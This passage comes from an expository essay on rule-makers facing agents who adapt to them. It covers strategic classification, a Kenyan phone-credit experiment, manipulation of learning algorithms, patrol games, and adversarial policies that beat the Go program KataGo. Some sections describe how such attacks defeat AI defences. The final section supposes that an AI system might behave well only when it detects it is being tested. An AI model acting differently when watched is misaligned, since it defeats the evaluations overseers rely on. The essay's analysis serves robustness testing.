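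By that standard, Taylor's formula is a binding rule only if the central bank has to follow it, and the Federal Reserve doesn't. The formula can still support the central bank's reputation by helping people notice departures from it, but they need to agree on the formula first. Taylor based his on only 24 quarters of data, from 1987 to 1992. When Chatelain and Ralf re-estimated it with revised figures, the weight on inflation was 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the formula left about 30% of the variation in the interest rate unexplained. A different equation, using only the previous quarter's interest rate and the output gap, left less than 4% unexplained. The Federal Reserve didn't have the revised figures at the time, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, how much discretion it appears to have used in those years depends heavily on which equation an observer chooses.

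## How should an algorithm decide about people who adapt to it?

A lender that approves loans by formula has much the same problem as a central bank, because applicants who know the formula will change whatever they easily can. But the lender makes a separate decision about each person, using *features* such as income or the number of bank accounts, and it can try to find out how hard each feature is to change.

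*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a leader-follower game. The controller publishes a rule that accepts some combinations of features and rejects others. Each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The controller wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything. For example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school chose pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

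### Moving the cut-off

Suppose that applicants with a credit score of 600 or more will repay and the rest won't. Approval is worth 100 to an applicant. Raising a score by one point costs 2 and doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay, so 50 points cost as much as approval is worth. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone above 550 raises their score to 600 and gets a loan. If it publishes 650, everyone above 600 gets a loan, and these are the right people. (Hardt and colleagues assume that people who would gain nothing by moving stay put, so this rule loses an applicant at exactly 600. With whole-number scores, the lender can avoid that by publishing 649.)

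The same method works with many features if costs are *separable*, which roughly means that every combination of features has a score and the cost of changing to a new combination is the difference between its score and that of the current one. Whatever rule the controller publishes, people will look for the accepted combination with the lowest score, and they get in if their own starting score is close enough to it. The controller therefore only has to choose one cut-off on the score, which is easy to compute even when the true pattern of who qualifies is very hard to learn. But no rule can do better than the best cut-off, because two people who start with the same score get the same decision, even if only one of them is qualified.

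Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, one that small changes can't improve. Both results describe the worst case. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

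### Who pays for the accuracy

With the cut-off at 650, an applicant with a score of 610 has to spend 80 to get a loan, even though she was already creditworthy. If scores are evenly spread, applicants between 600 and 650 spend 50 each on average, half of what the loan is worth to them. With the cut-off at 600, applicants between 550 and 600 would have spent the same amount in total. The higher cut-off therefore moves the expense of gaming from unqualified applicants to qualified ones without reducing the total waste. The lender avoids bad loans, but each of those loans was worth 100 to the person who got it, so the change benefits lender and applicants taken together only if a bad loan costs the lender more than 100.

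In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues used the term *social burden* for the effort qualified people must make to be accepted. They proved that this burden rises whenever an institution makes its decisions more accurate by tightening its rule against gaming.

The burden also falls unevenly if some people find it harder to change their features. Suppose a second group of applicants pays 4 per point instead of 2, perhaps because they have less spare cash to move between accounts, and so can raise their scores by only 25 points. A cut-off of 650, which is right for the first group, turns away qualified members of the second whose original scores are between 600 and 625. Lowering it to 625 corrects this but lets in unqualified members of the first group with original scores between 575 and 600. Any cut-off in between makes both mistakes. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed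 more generally in 2019 that when one group has higher costs, the best single rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one.

They also found that a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 625 because it especially dislikes turning away good customers. It then pays half of the second group's costs, so everyone pays 2 per point, and raises the cut-off to 650. It now makes no mistakes. But a member of the second group with a score of 610, who used to spend 60, now spends 80, and one with 630, who used to spend nothing, spends 40. Members of the first group also lose, since they face a higher cut-off at the same cost per point. If the groups are equally large and scores are evenly spread, the lender still gains as long as a bad loan costs it more than 100.

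Lenders can also audit applicants, an option that *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues the theory has neglected. Suppose the lender checks a fifth of all applications, and an applicant caught with an inflated score loses the loan and pays a penalty of 400. The expected gain from inflating a score is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, even before subtracting the cost of inflating it, so nobody does. The lender can publish 600, and qualified applicants pay nothing. But the lender must be able to tell an inflated score from an earned one. It must also keep paying for checks that never catch anyone, and it will be tempted to skip them once applicants have submitted honest scores.

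### Gaming or improvement?

Applicants who raise their scores by paying off debts may also become more likely to repay. If every point gained is a real improvement, a cut-off of 600 is right, because everyone who reaches it has become creditworthy. If half of each point is real, the lowest cut-off that keeps out bad borrowers is 625, because the weakest applicants who try to reach it start at 575 and end up as creditworthy as someone who began at 600. If none of the gain is real, the lowest such cut-off is 650. The lender's past data and the applicants' costs could be identical in all three cases.

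John Miller, Milli and Moritz Hardt used this distinction in 2020 to define *gaming* as changing a feature without changing the outcome it predicts, and *improvement* as changing something that causes the outcome. They proved that designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Past data might show that people with savings repay their loans, but not whether someone who starts saving to please a lender will repay. Economists faced the same identification problem with interest rates and inflation, and the remedy is similar. The lender could offer a random group of applicants a reward for saving and see whether they repay more often than the rest.

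A lender that knows the causes of repayment could use only those in its formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) that this can make people's efforts productive but predictions less accurate. Even a feature that people can game may be worth keeping. In 1973 Michael Spence described how a degree could reveal ability even if studying taught nothing, because able people find it easier to get one. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the 2023 paper's project, includes a simulation of this kind, in which gaming made even a naive rule more accurate.

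### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and his co-authors also tested a rule designed to withstand gaming on people who were paid to game it. They know of no earlier test of this kind. They ran the test in Nairobi because about 27% of adults in Kenya had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender at the time. These lenders judge applicants partly by how they use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to its predictions about them.

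*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 participants who used a phone app. In some weeks the app only recorded how they normally used their phones, and the researchers compared this with survey answers about income and other characteristics. In other weeks it offered randomly chosen rewards for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent, to measure how easily people could change each habit. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to a reward as the number of people they called during working hours.

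In the last step, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The app used either a standard rule or a *strategy-robust* rule, which allowed for the measured costs of gaming. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula in plain language and could use sliders to try out different behaviours.

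The robust rule gives less weight to behaviours that people can easily change. This is necessary because some people can game the algorithm more easily than others. A participant at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. If everyone responded equally, the app could instead subtract the same amount from every payment.

A simplified version with one behaviour shows how to choose the weight. Suppose that the right payment for each person equals their normal level of the behaviour, which has a variance of 1 across people. If the rule gives the behaviour a weight of β, people increase it by different amounts, and these increases have a variance of β². After correcting for the average increase, the rule's mean squared error is

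(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The standard rule sets the weight β at 1, which would be perfect without gaming. With gaming, its error is 1, no better than ignoring the behaviour. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. A controller that kept retraining would settle at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32, so in this case the stable point is only slightly worse than the optimal one.

The table gives the typical difference (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the characteristics it tried to guess.

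| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its error 23% larger. Switching to the robust rule when disclosing the formula limited the increase to 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). But for income alone, the robust rule's advantage was only $0.19, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

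This is good evidence that a controller can anticipate gaming by real people. The model was worse at predicting how much harm gaming would do. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, which was close to the actual error, but $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far more than the actual $4.64. People had only a week to respond to each formula, and borrowers with months to respond might do more damage. The rules for income and intelligence also had little accuracy to lose. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between people in income and intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate.

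Keeping the formula secret worked well over a single week. When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they knew it. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can last, since formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. European law also requires some disclosure of how automated decisions work.

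The robust rule needs estimates of what it costs people to change each behaviour, and measuring these costs requires experiments. The online appendix shows that a lender can estimate them even if it sees each applicant only once. If people are already gaming the lender's existing rule, it still has to vary the rewards for each behaviour at random. A cheaper method is to ask people to guess how strongly others would respond to each reward. When 171 people guessed this for Kenyans, their guesses were only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30). Yet a rule based on these guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 for income, against $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the robust rule with measured costs. For intelligence, all three were about equally accurate.

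Retraining would not have required cost estimates. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, it came close to matching the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining.

### The slower side leads

Tijana Zrnic and colleagues showed in 2021 that who leads depends on how often each side updates, so publishing a rule doesn't by itself make the lender the leader. A lender that keeps its formula for a year leads applicants who adjust to it within weeks. But if the lender retrains every night and applicants change their habits over months, the lender responds to the applicants, who are now the leaders. A lender that can choose how often to update can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

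The lender may do just as well by following, which means adjusting its cut-off after applicants act. Suppose all applicants take advice from the same company, which considers telling them to raise their scores by 20 points. A lender that updates quickly would move its cut-off from 600 to 620, so each applicant would have spent 40 for nothing. The company therefore advises them to leave their scores alone. The lender then approves the right people at 600, as accurately as with the published cut-off of 650, and nobody spends anything to prove they qualify. Zrnic and colleagues found that in some standard learning problems both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow.

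The example works only if applicants act together. One person with a score of 590 can spend 20 to get a loan worth 100, and the lender won't change its cut-off because of her. But if many applicants reason this way, the arrangement fails.

### Misleading an algorithm that learns

An applicant who deals with an algorithm once can only try to get a better decision. Someone who deals with it repeatedly may also accept a worse decision now to change what the algorithm learns.

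Suppose a buyer wants one item a day and values it at 10. The seller doesn't know whether the value is 10 or 5, so his algorithm starts with a price of 8. The price stays at 8 if the buyer accepts, but if he refuses, the algorithm treats his value as 5 and lowers the price to 4. The buyer gains 2 every day if he accepts, whereas refusing once gains him nothing today and 6 on every later day, so he refuses unless he cares very little about later days.

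The seller can respond by learning more slowly. If it keeps the price at 8 for several days before lowering it, a buyer with a daily discount factor of 0.9 will pay 8 once the wait reaches 11 days. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller needs a wait of 110 days, and a buyer who doesn't discount the future will hold out through any fixed wait. But a buyer who really values the item at 5 buys nothing during the wait. The seller also has to commit to the wait, because after the first refusal it would like to cut the price at once.

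Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed proved general results of this kind in 2013 for automated markets in online advertising. They defined the seller's loss as the shortfall from what it would earn if the buyer bought whenever the price was below his value. A suitable algorithm can bring the average loss per round towards zero if the buyer discounts the future, but otherwise every algorithm can lose a fixed amount per round, however long it runs.

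With many buyers, the seller can base each buyer's price on what the others do, so that no one gains by refusing an offer. In 2018 Zhiyi Huang, Jinyan Liu and Xiangning Wang used a related method from data privacy, which adds noise so that no single bidder has much influence on later prices. The noise makes the seller's learning less precise, and the method doesn't help a seller with only one large customer.

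### Exploiting a no-regret algorithm

The no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo used to reach stability can also be manipulated. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, an agent who plays repeatedly against such an algorithm can get at least as much as he would as the leader. He only has to repeat the strategy that a leader would commit to, and the algorithm learns to respond to it. If the algorithm has three or more actions, he can sometimes do even better.

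In the following game, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the algorithm's.

| | Algorithm plays X | Algorithm plays Y | Algorithm plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent would like to play B against Z. But a leader who plays B more than half the time gets Y in response, and one who plays B half the time or less gains nothing from Z on average, so a leader can't earn more than 0.

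Now suppose the algorithm nearly always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, as many common no-regret algorithms do. The agent plays A for 500 rounds while the algorithm plays X. Over those rounds, Y would have earned −500. The agent then switches to B. After about 50 rounds, X's total falls below zero and the algorithm switches to Z. Y is now the best response, but it needs 500 rounds to make up its deficit. The agent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, so it averages about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

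The algorithm ends with a total of about zero, and no single action played in all 1,000 rounds would have done better. It has therefore met its no-regret guarantee, even though the agent exploited it. Deng and colleagues describe the agent's best plan as the solution to a control problem. Optimal control requires a passive system, and the algorithm is one because it responds only to past play.

A stricter guarantee prevents this. An algorithm has no *swap regret* if it could not have gained noticeably by replacing any one action with another in every round where it played that action. The algorithm in the example would have earned 450 more by playing Y whenever it played Z. Deng and colleagues proved that an agent can't get more than a leader's payoff from an algorithm without swap regret. In 2024 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Schneider gave another reason to prefer such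 algorithms. They showed that for some widely used no-regret algorithms, another algorithm does at least as well against every kind of opponent and better against some. Algorithms without swap regret still let the agent be the leader, and they learn more slowly. With n actions, the classic method needs roughly n times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

### A defender that learns from attacks

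Jiarui Gan and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can mislead a defender who learns from past attacks. Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites, A and B. If the attacker hits an unguarded site, the defender loses 3 at A or 1 at B, and the attacker gains 1 at A or 3 at B. A defender who knew the attacker's gains would guard A 26% of the time and B the rest. The attacker would still prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.26 on average.

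To learn the attacker's preferences, the defender tries different schedules and watches where he attacks. The attacker can pretend to value A at 3 and B at 1 by attacking A unless the guard is there more than 75% of the time. The defender then guards A 76% of the time and loses 0.76, while the attacker's gain from B rises from 0.78 to 2.28. A defender that learned nothing and prepared for the worst would have guarded A 75% of the time and lost 0.75. Gan and colleagues found that deception normally reduces the defender to the cautious strategy it could have chosen without any data.

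Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a response for each kind of attacker he might appear to face, even if that response is not always the one that looks best. Here, if the attacker seems to prefer A, the defender should guard A only 74% of the time. An attacker who really prefers A then attacks it, and the defender loses 0.78 instead of 0.76. A pretender must also attack A to keep up the act, which gives him 0.26, less than the 0.78 he gets by being honest. This small sacrifice is enough because only two kinds of attacker are possible. If the attacker could imitate any preferences in between, the defender would have to give up much more to make honesty the better choice.

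## Do the results carry over to AI systems facing opponents who adapt?

A company can check how many of last year's attacks a new network intrusion detector would have stopped, but attackers will notice which methods now fail and try others. An *adaptive opponent* observes or infers the defence and changes its conduct in response. Lucas's argument applies almost unchanged to such opponents, but the value of commitment depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict.

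Suppose 90% of last year's attackers used method A and 10% used method B. The new detector stops every A attack and half of the B attacks, so it would have stopped 95% of last year's attacks. Suppose also that a successful attack is worth 10, and that preparing one costs 1 with A and 3 with B. Without a detector, A earned 9 and B earned 7, so most attackers chose A. With the detector, A loses 1, while B still earns 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average. The attackers therefore switch to B, and the detector stops only 50% of attacks.

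The 95% figure is a reduced-form relation, because it depends on what attackers chose to do under the old defence. The attackers' costs and gains are closer to structural parameters. A company that knew them could predict the switch, and would also see that it doesn't need to stop every B attack. If it stopped 80% of them, attackers would lose 1 on average per B attack and would gain from neither method.

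Many economic equations stayed usable after a policy change because people were slow to notice it. People defending software can't count on such a delay, because attackers have a lot to gain from studying the defence. If attackers can get a copy, they can practise against it in private before they attack.

### When does it pay to commit?

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how to compute the best strategy for a leader to commit to. They illustrated the value of commitment with a small game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

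| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player earns 1 more by playing Up than Down, whatever the column player does. The column player knows this and plays Left, so the row player gets 2. If the row player could commit to Down, the column player would choose Right, and the row player would get 3.

The row player does better still by committing to a random choice. Let p be the probability of Up. The column player expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most one half. If the column player chooses Right, the row player expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches 3.5 when p is one half.

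The column player is indifferent when the mix is exactly even, and the calculation assumes that he then chooses Right. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the most widely used definition of a solution to leader-follower games also breaks ties in the leader's favour. The assumption matters little here, because a probability of 0.49 gives the row player 3.49 without it. The column player gets only 0.5 from the even mix, half of what he gets without commitment.

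For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the mix with the highest payoff for itself among those that make that action a best response. The best of these mixes is the best commitment. In the example, the best mix that leads to Left gives the row player 2, and the best one that leads to Right gives 3.5. Each search is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), Conitzer argues that the more natural approach, which treats each announcement as the first move of a longer game, offers little help in finding an efficient method. The problem becomes NP-hard if the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower it faces.

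### When one side's loss is the other's gain

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose one dog team has to protect three airport terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal causes a loss of 8 at terminal 1, 4 at terminal 2 and 2 at terminal 3. An attack on a terminal with the team fails. The attacker knows how often the team visits each terminal and wants to cause the largest possible loss.

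| Schedule | Attacker's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | 4 |
| Each terminal a third of the time | Terminal 1 | 5.33 |
| Terminal 1 two thirds of the time, terminal 2 one third | Terminal 1 or 2 | 2.67 |

Choosing each terminal with equal probability is worse than keeping a fixed schedule. The best mix leaves out terminal 3, because an attack there causes a loss of only 2.

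The police could publish this mix without losing anything, as long as they hid where the team would be on any given day. If they kept the mix secret, the attacker's best strategy would be to choose terminal 1 a third of the time and terminal 2 otherwise, and the expected loss would again be 2.67. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this equality holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game in which both sides can randomise. As *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) explains, a leader in such a game can't get more by committing to a mix than the *minimax value*, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

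A defender can do better than the minimax value by exploiting opponents' mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to do this by training against deliberately flawed players as well as strong ones. Exploiting mistakes is risky because opponents can adapt. If attackers always chose terminal 1, the police could keep the dog team there and lose nothing, but once an attacker noticed, the loss would be 4 instead of 2.67.

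Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover leaders who can't randomise. If the police had to announce a fixed post, they would lose 4, but they would lose nothing if the attacker had to announce his target first. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which both sides fix a whole plan in advance. A leader and an opponent start at the same point and move in the same direction for six hours (the original allows any length of time), each at a speed between 0 and 1. The leader loses the square of the final distance between them, and the opponent gains it. If the leader announces her plan first, her best choice is to move at half speed and end at 3. The opponent then stands still or moves at full speed, ending 3 away from her, and she loses 9. If he has to announce first, she copies him and loses nothing.

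The leader's plan is also time inconsistent. Suppose the opponent stands still. After four hours the leader is at 2, and the opponent can get no further than 2 in the remaining time. If she could replan, she would stop and lose 4 instead of continuing to 3 and losing 9. She would therefore benefit from the freedom to change her plan, which harmed Kydland and Prescott's government. If she could watch the opponent and respond throughout, she would lose nothing.

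A second example from Li and colleagues has two followers, whose combined gain is the leader's loss. Under the leader's first option, the followers can settle on 2 each or 3 each. Under her second, they can settle on 1 each or 100 each. A leader who expects them to settle on whatever suits her best will choose the second option, hoping to lose only 2. But they will settle on 100 each, and she will lose 200, when she would have lost at most 6 with the first option. Optimism about ties made almost no difference in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, but similar optimism can lead to much larger losses when there are several followers.

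### Patrols at airports and in wildlife parks

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where and when to set up road checkpoints and patrol the terminals with dogs. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California had developed it. For each target, the police estimated how much they would lose and the attacker would gain from an attack, with and without a patrol there. Because they didn't know who might attack, they described several types of attacker and gave each a probability.

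ARMOR then computed the mix of patrols with the best expected result, assuming each type of attacker would choose its own best target, and drew each schedule at random from that mix. With eight targets and ten types, there are about a billion combinations of responses, too many to list in practice. Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues had found a way to handle all the types in a single optimisation problem without listing the combinations.

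Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether these schedules prevent them, so the researchers relied mainly on simulations and the judgement of security staff. The simulations show that the computed mix beats simpler schedules if attackers behave as the model assumes, but they can't test that assumption.

In experiments where Tambe's group paid volunteers to play the attacker, many didn't choose the best target, and schedules that allowed for such mistakes protected the defender better than schedules that assumed perfect best responses. A common way to allow for mistakes is a *quantal response* model, in which people usually choose better options but often choose the worse of two that are nearly equal.

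The earlier example of a defender with one guard for two sites shows why this matters. She values site A more and the attacker values site B more, so she guards A 26% of the time, just enough to make him prefer B. He expects 0.78 from B and 0.74 from A, a difference a real attacker might not notice. If he attacks A, she loses 2.22 on average, compared with 0.26 if he attacks B.

Suppose the odds that he chooses B over A are e^(3d) to 1, where d is how much more he expects from B. When d is 0.04, he attacks A 47% of the time, and the defender loses 1.18 on average. If she guards A half the time, d rises to 1, he attacks A only 5% of the time, and she loses 0.55 on average. A defender who expects some mistakes should therefore make the target she prefers him to attack clearly more attractive to him. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, an attacker's mistakes can't raise her average loss above the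 minimax value if she uses her minimax mix.

In 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a system with a quantal response model to plan its patrols in the port of Boston. A Coast Guard team that played attackers judged the new patrols to be a better deterrent than the old ones. The team's judgment is more informative than a simulation, but the team was only imagining what real attackers would do.

Poaching provides more data, because poachers set snares all the time. Thanh Nguyen and colleagues fitted a model of poachers' choices to 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In 2017 Debarun Kar and colleagues found that decision trees, which make predictions by applying a series of simple tests to each area, predicted poaching there better than models of this kind. Rangers then spent a month patrolling two areas they had rarely visited but the trees marked as risky. They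 found a poached elephant and removed several snares.

This suggests that poachers' responses to the patrols were far from optimal, and that other features of an area did more to determine where they set snares. But the field test measured whether the model could find snares under the existing patrols. If rangers moved to the risky areas permanently, poachers might move too, which would make the old predictions less accurate. Lily Xu and colleagues estimated in 2021 that heavier patrolling of an area reduced later poaching there, so poachers do respond to some extent. To know how much poaching a new patrol schedule would prevent, rangers have to measure that response, including any poaching that moves elsewhere.

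### An opponent trained to beat a Go program

With a handful of terminals, the police can compute the best mix exactly. The board game Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute perfect play. Because Go is a zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, a perfect program would never lose a game it could have won, even to an opponent who had read its code. If a published program keeps losing to an opponent, its play must therefore have flaws, because predictability alone can't explain the losses.

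In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such flaws in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opponent against a fixed copy of it. The opponent could see what KataGo's neural network would play in any position and used this to plan ahead, but it had no access to the network's weights.

Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

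The researchers trained a second opponent against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used a total of 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million search steps per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Training the second opponent took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

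The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the rings, often estimating its own chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the opponent's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used the same method to beat several other leading programs.

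KataGo learned by playing against itself, which resembles the retraining loop that leads to a stable point. If self-play had made it a best response to itself, no opponent could win more than half its games against it, as long as the players took turns going first. But KataGo trained only against the moves it tended to play itself, so it was stable only against a narrow range of opponents.

### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

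In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 test games against the new version. A test this small is consistent with a true win rate of up to 7%, but the main problem was that the opponent had not adapted to the new version. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the defended versions, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching more deeply. More test games against the original opponent would not have revealed this weakness.

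Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of the others, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type of network had caused the blind spot. Each defended program lost many games to an opponent trained against it afterwards.

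| Defended program | Search steps per move | Later opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four opponents in the table used variants of the cyclic attack. The rings differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them, but a human can learn to handle all of them from one simple explanation. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but only when KataGo used far less search.

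The nine-round experiment shows how misleading tests against old opponents can be. The final version of KataGo could beat all eight earlier opponents, but the ninth, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for the defended program, won 42% of games, as the table shows. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new opponent that had never played the intermediate versions. With less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, it learned to win 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps.

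The defences still helped. That new opponent won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, and more training didn't help it. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, the win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing power.

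### Go and other games since 2024

KataGo's release notes from August 2024 to May 2026 list no fix for cyclic attacks (KataGo, 2026). In October 2025 the developers added an experimental feature for analysing games. If KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked when a user steps forward through a game, it can now use that discovery when the user steps back. In May 2026 they added experimental support for training transformers, the type of network that had also lost to a cyclic attack in 2024. The developers distribute newly trained networks separately from these releases, so KataGo may have become harder to beat in ways the notes don't mention.

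In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The match is weak evidence about KataGo's blind spots, because the conditions favoured him. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The head start was worth about 18.5 points, and he won by 11.5. The newspaper describes a calm contest over territory, which doesn't sound like a cyclic attack.

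Research on other games suggests that Go isn't unusual. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to check every move against perfect play. Programs trained like KataGo could play very well on average and still repeatedly miss the moves that perfect play requires. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the moves available to programs trained by self-play. In the smallest of a family of poker games, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random, and in the largest it did 4.8 times as much. The programs did not recover with further training.

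Defences outside games have a similar history. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against a particular attack, others break it with a new attack, and someone proposes the next defence. Safeguards for language models have often stopped known attacks but failed against attackers who adapted.

### Testing against opponents who respond

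A useful way to test a finished defence is to keep it fixed, train or hire an opponent to beat it, and measure how often that opponent succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) applies this test to programs trained in several ways to play a two-player game. The new opponents learned to win more than half their games against every program, including 94% against one that had trained against a varied group of opponents.

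The result means little unless the testers also report what the opponent knew and what resources it had. Wang and colleagues' opponent could query KataGo's network without limit, which is realistic for software that anyone can download. An opponent with less access may still succeed. Without further training, the cyclic attack also beat two other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A company that keeps its own system secret should therefore consider what an attacker could learn from a similar public one.

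The budget matters because an opponent with enough computing power will eventually beat any imperfect system. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge a Go program partly by how much computing power an opponent needs to learn to beat it. They also consider how well the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more, and whether it loses through blunders a human would avoid. For a real system, testers can compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. Training the cyclic opponent took about 2,220 days on one graphics processor, which would cost about $56,000 at a rental price of, say, $25 a day. An attacker is unlikely to spend that much to win a friendly game, but might spend it to rob a bank. The attacker can also reuse a successful attack, and in Go other people could repeat it without paying for training.

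An opponent may fail because the defence is good or because the opponent is poor. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate versions of KataGo looked relatively safe because the opponents trained against them won few games. The ninth opponent later beat all three versions, so the earlier opponents had probably got stuck during training. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but because a failure may reflect only the opponent used and its budget, testers should try several kinds of opponent and report how their success changes as their budgets grow.

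In games that aren't zero-sum, the test opponent also needs realistic goals. If testers reward it only for making the system fail, it may sabotage a shared task, which doesn't show how the system would cope with a partner who wants the task done. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a way to train opponents that look for weaknesses but still act sensibly in their own interest. One of these opponents exposed a program that relied on its partner always passing it clockwise. When the partner followed a different convention, the two blocked each other.

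A defender can also keep updating the system after release, as Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. But each update has to come before attackers have exploited the last weakness, and a defence that learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to mislead it. Testers therefore have to evaluate the whole updating procedure against an opponent over many rounds, because testing only the current version won't show how an attacker could influence later ones.

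## What changes when the controlled agents are AI systems?

Researchers can try thousands of tax schedules on simulated citizens that learn, which no government can do with real ones. The results are useful only if the simulated citizens respond to a new policy as people would. AI systems can also be the agents actually being controlled, as when a developer tests a model before deciding whether to release it. The test is then part of the policy, and good behaviour in the test predicts good behaviour in use only if the system doesn't tell the two apart or doesn't act on the difference.

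### Taxpayers that learn by trial and error
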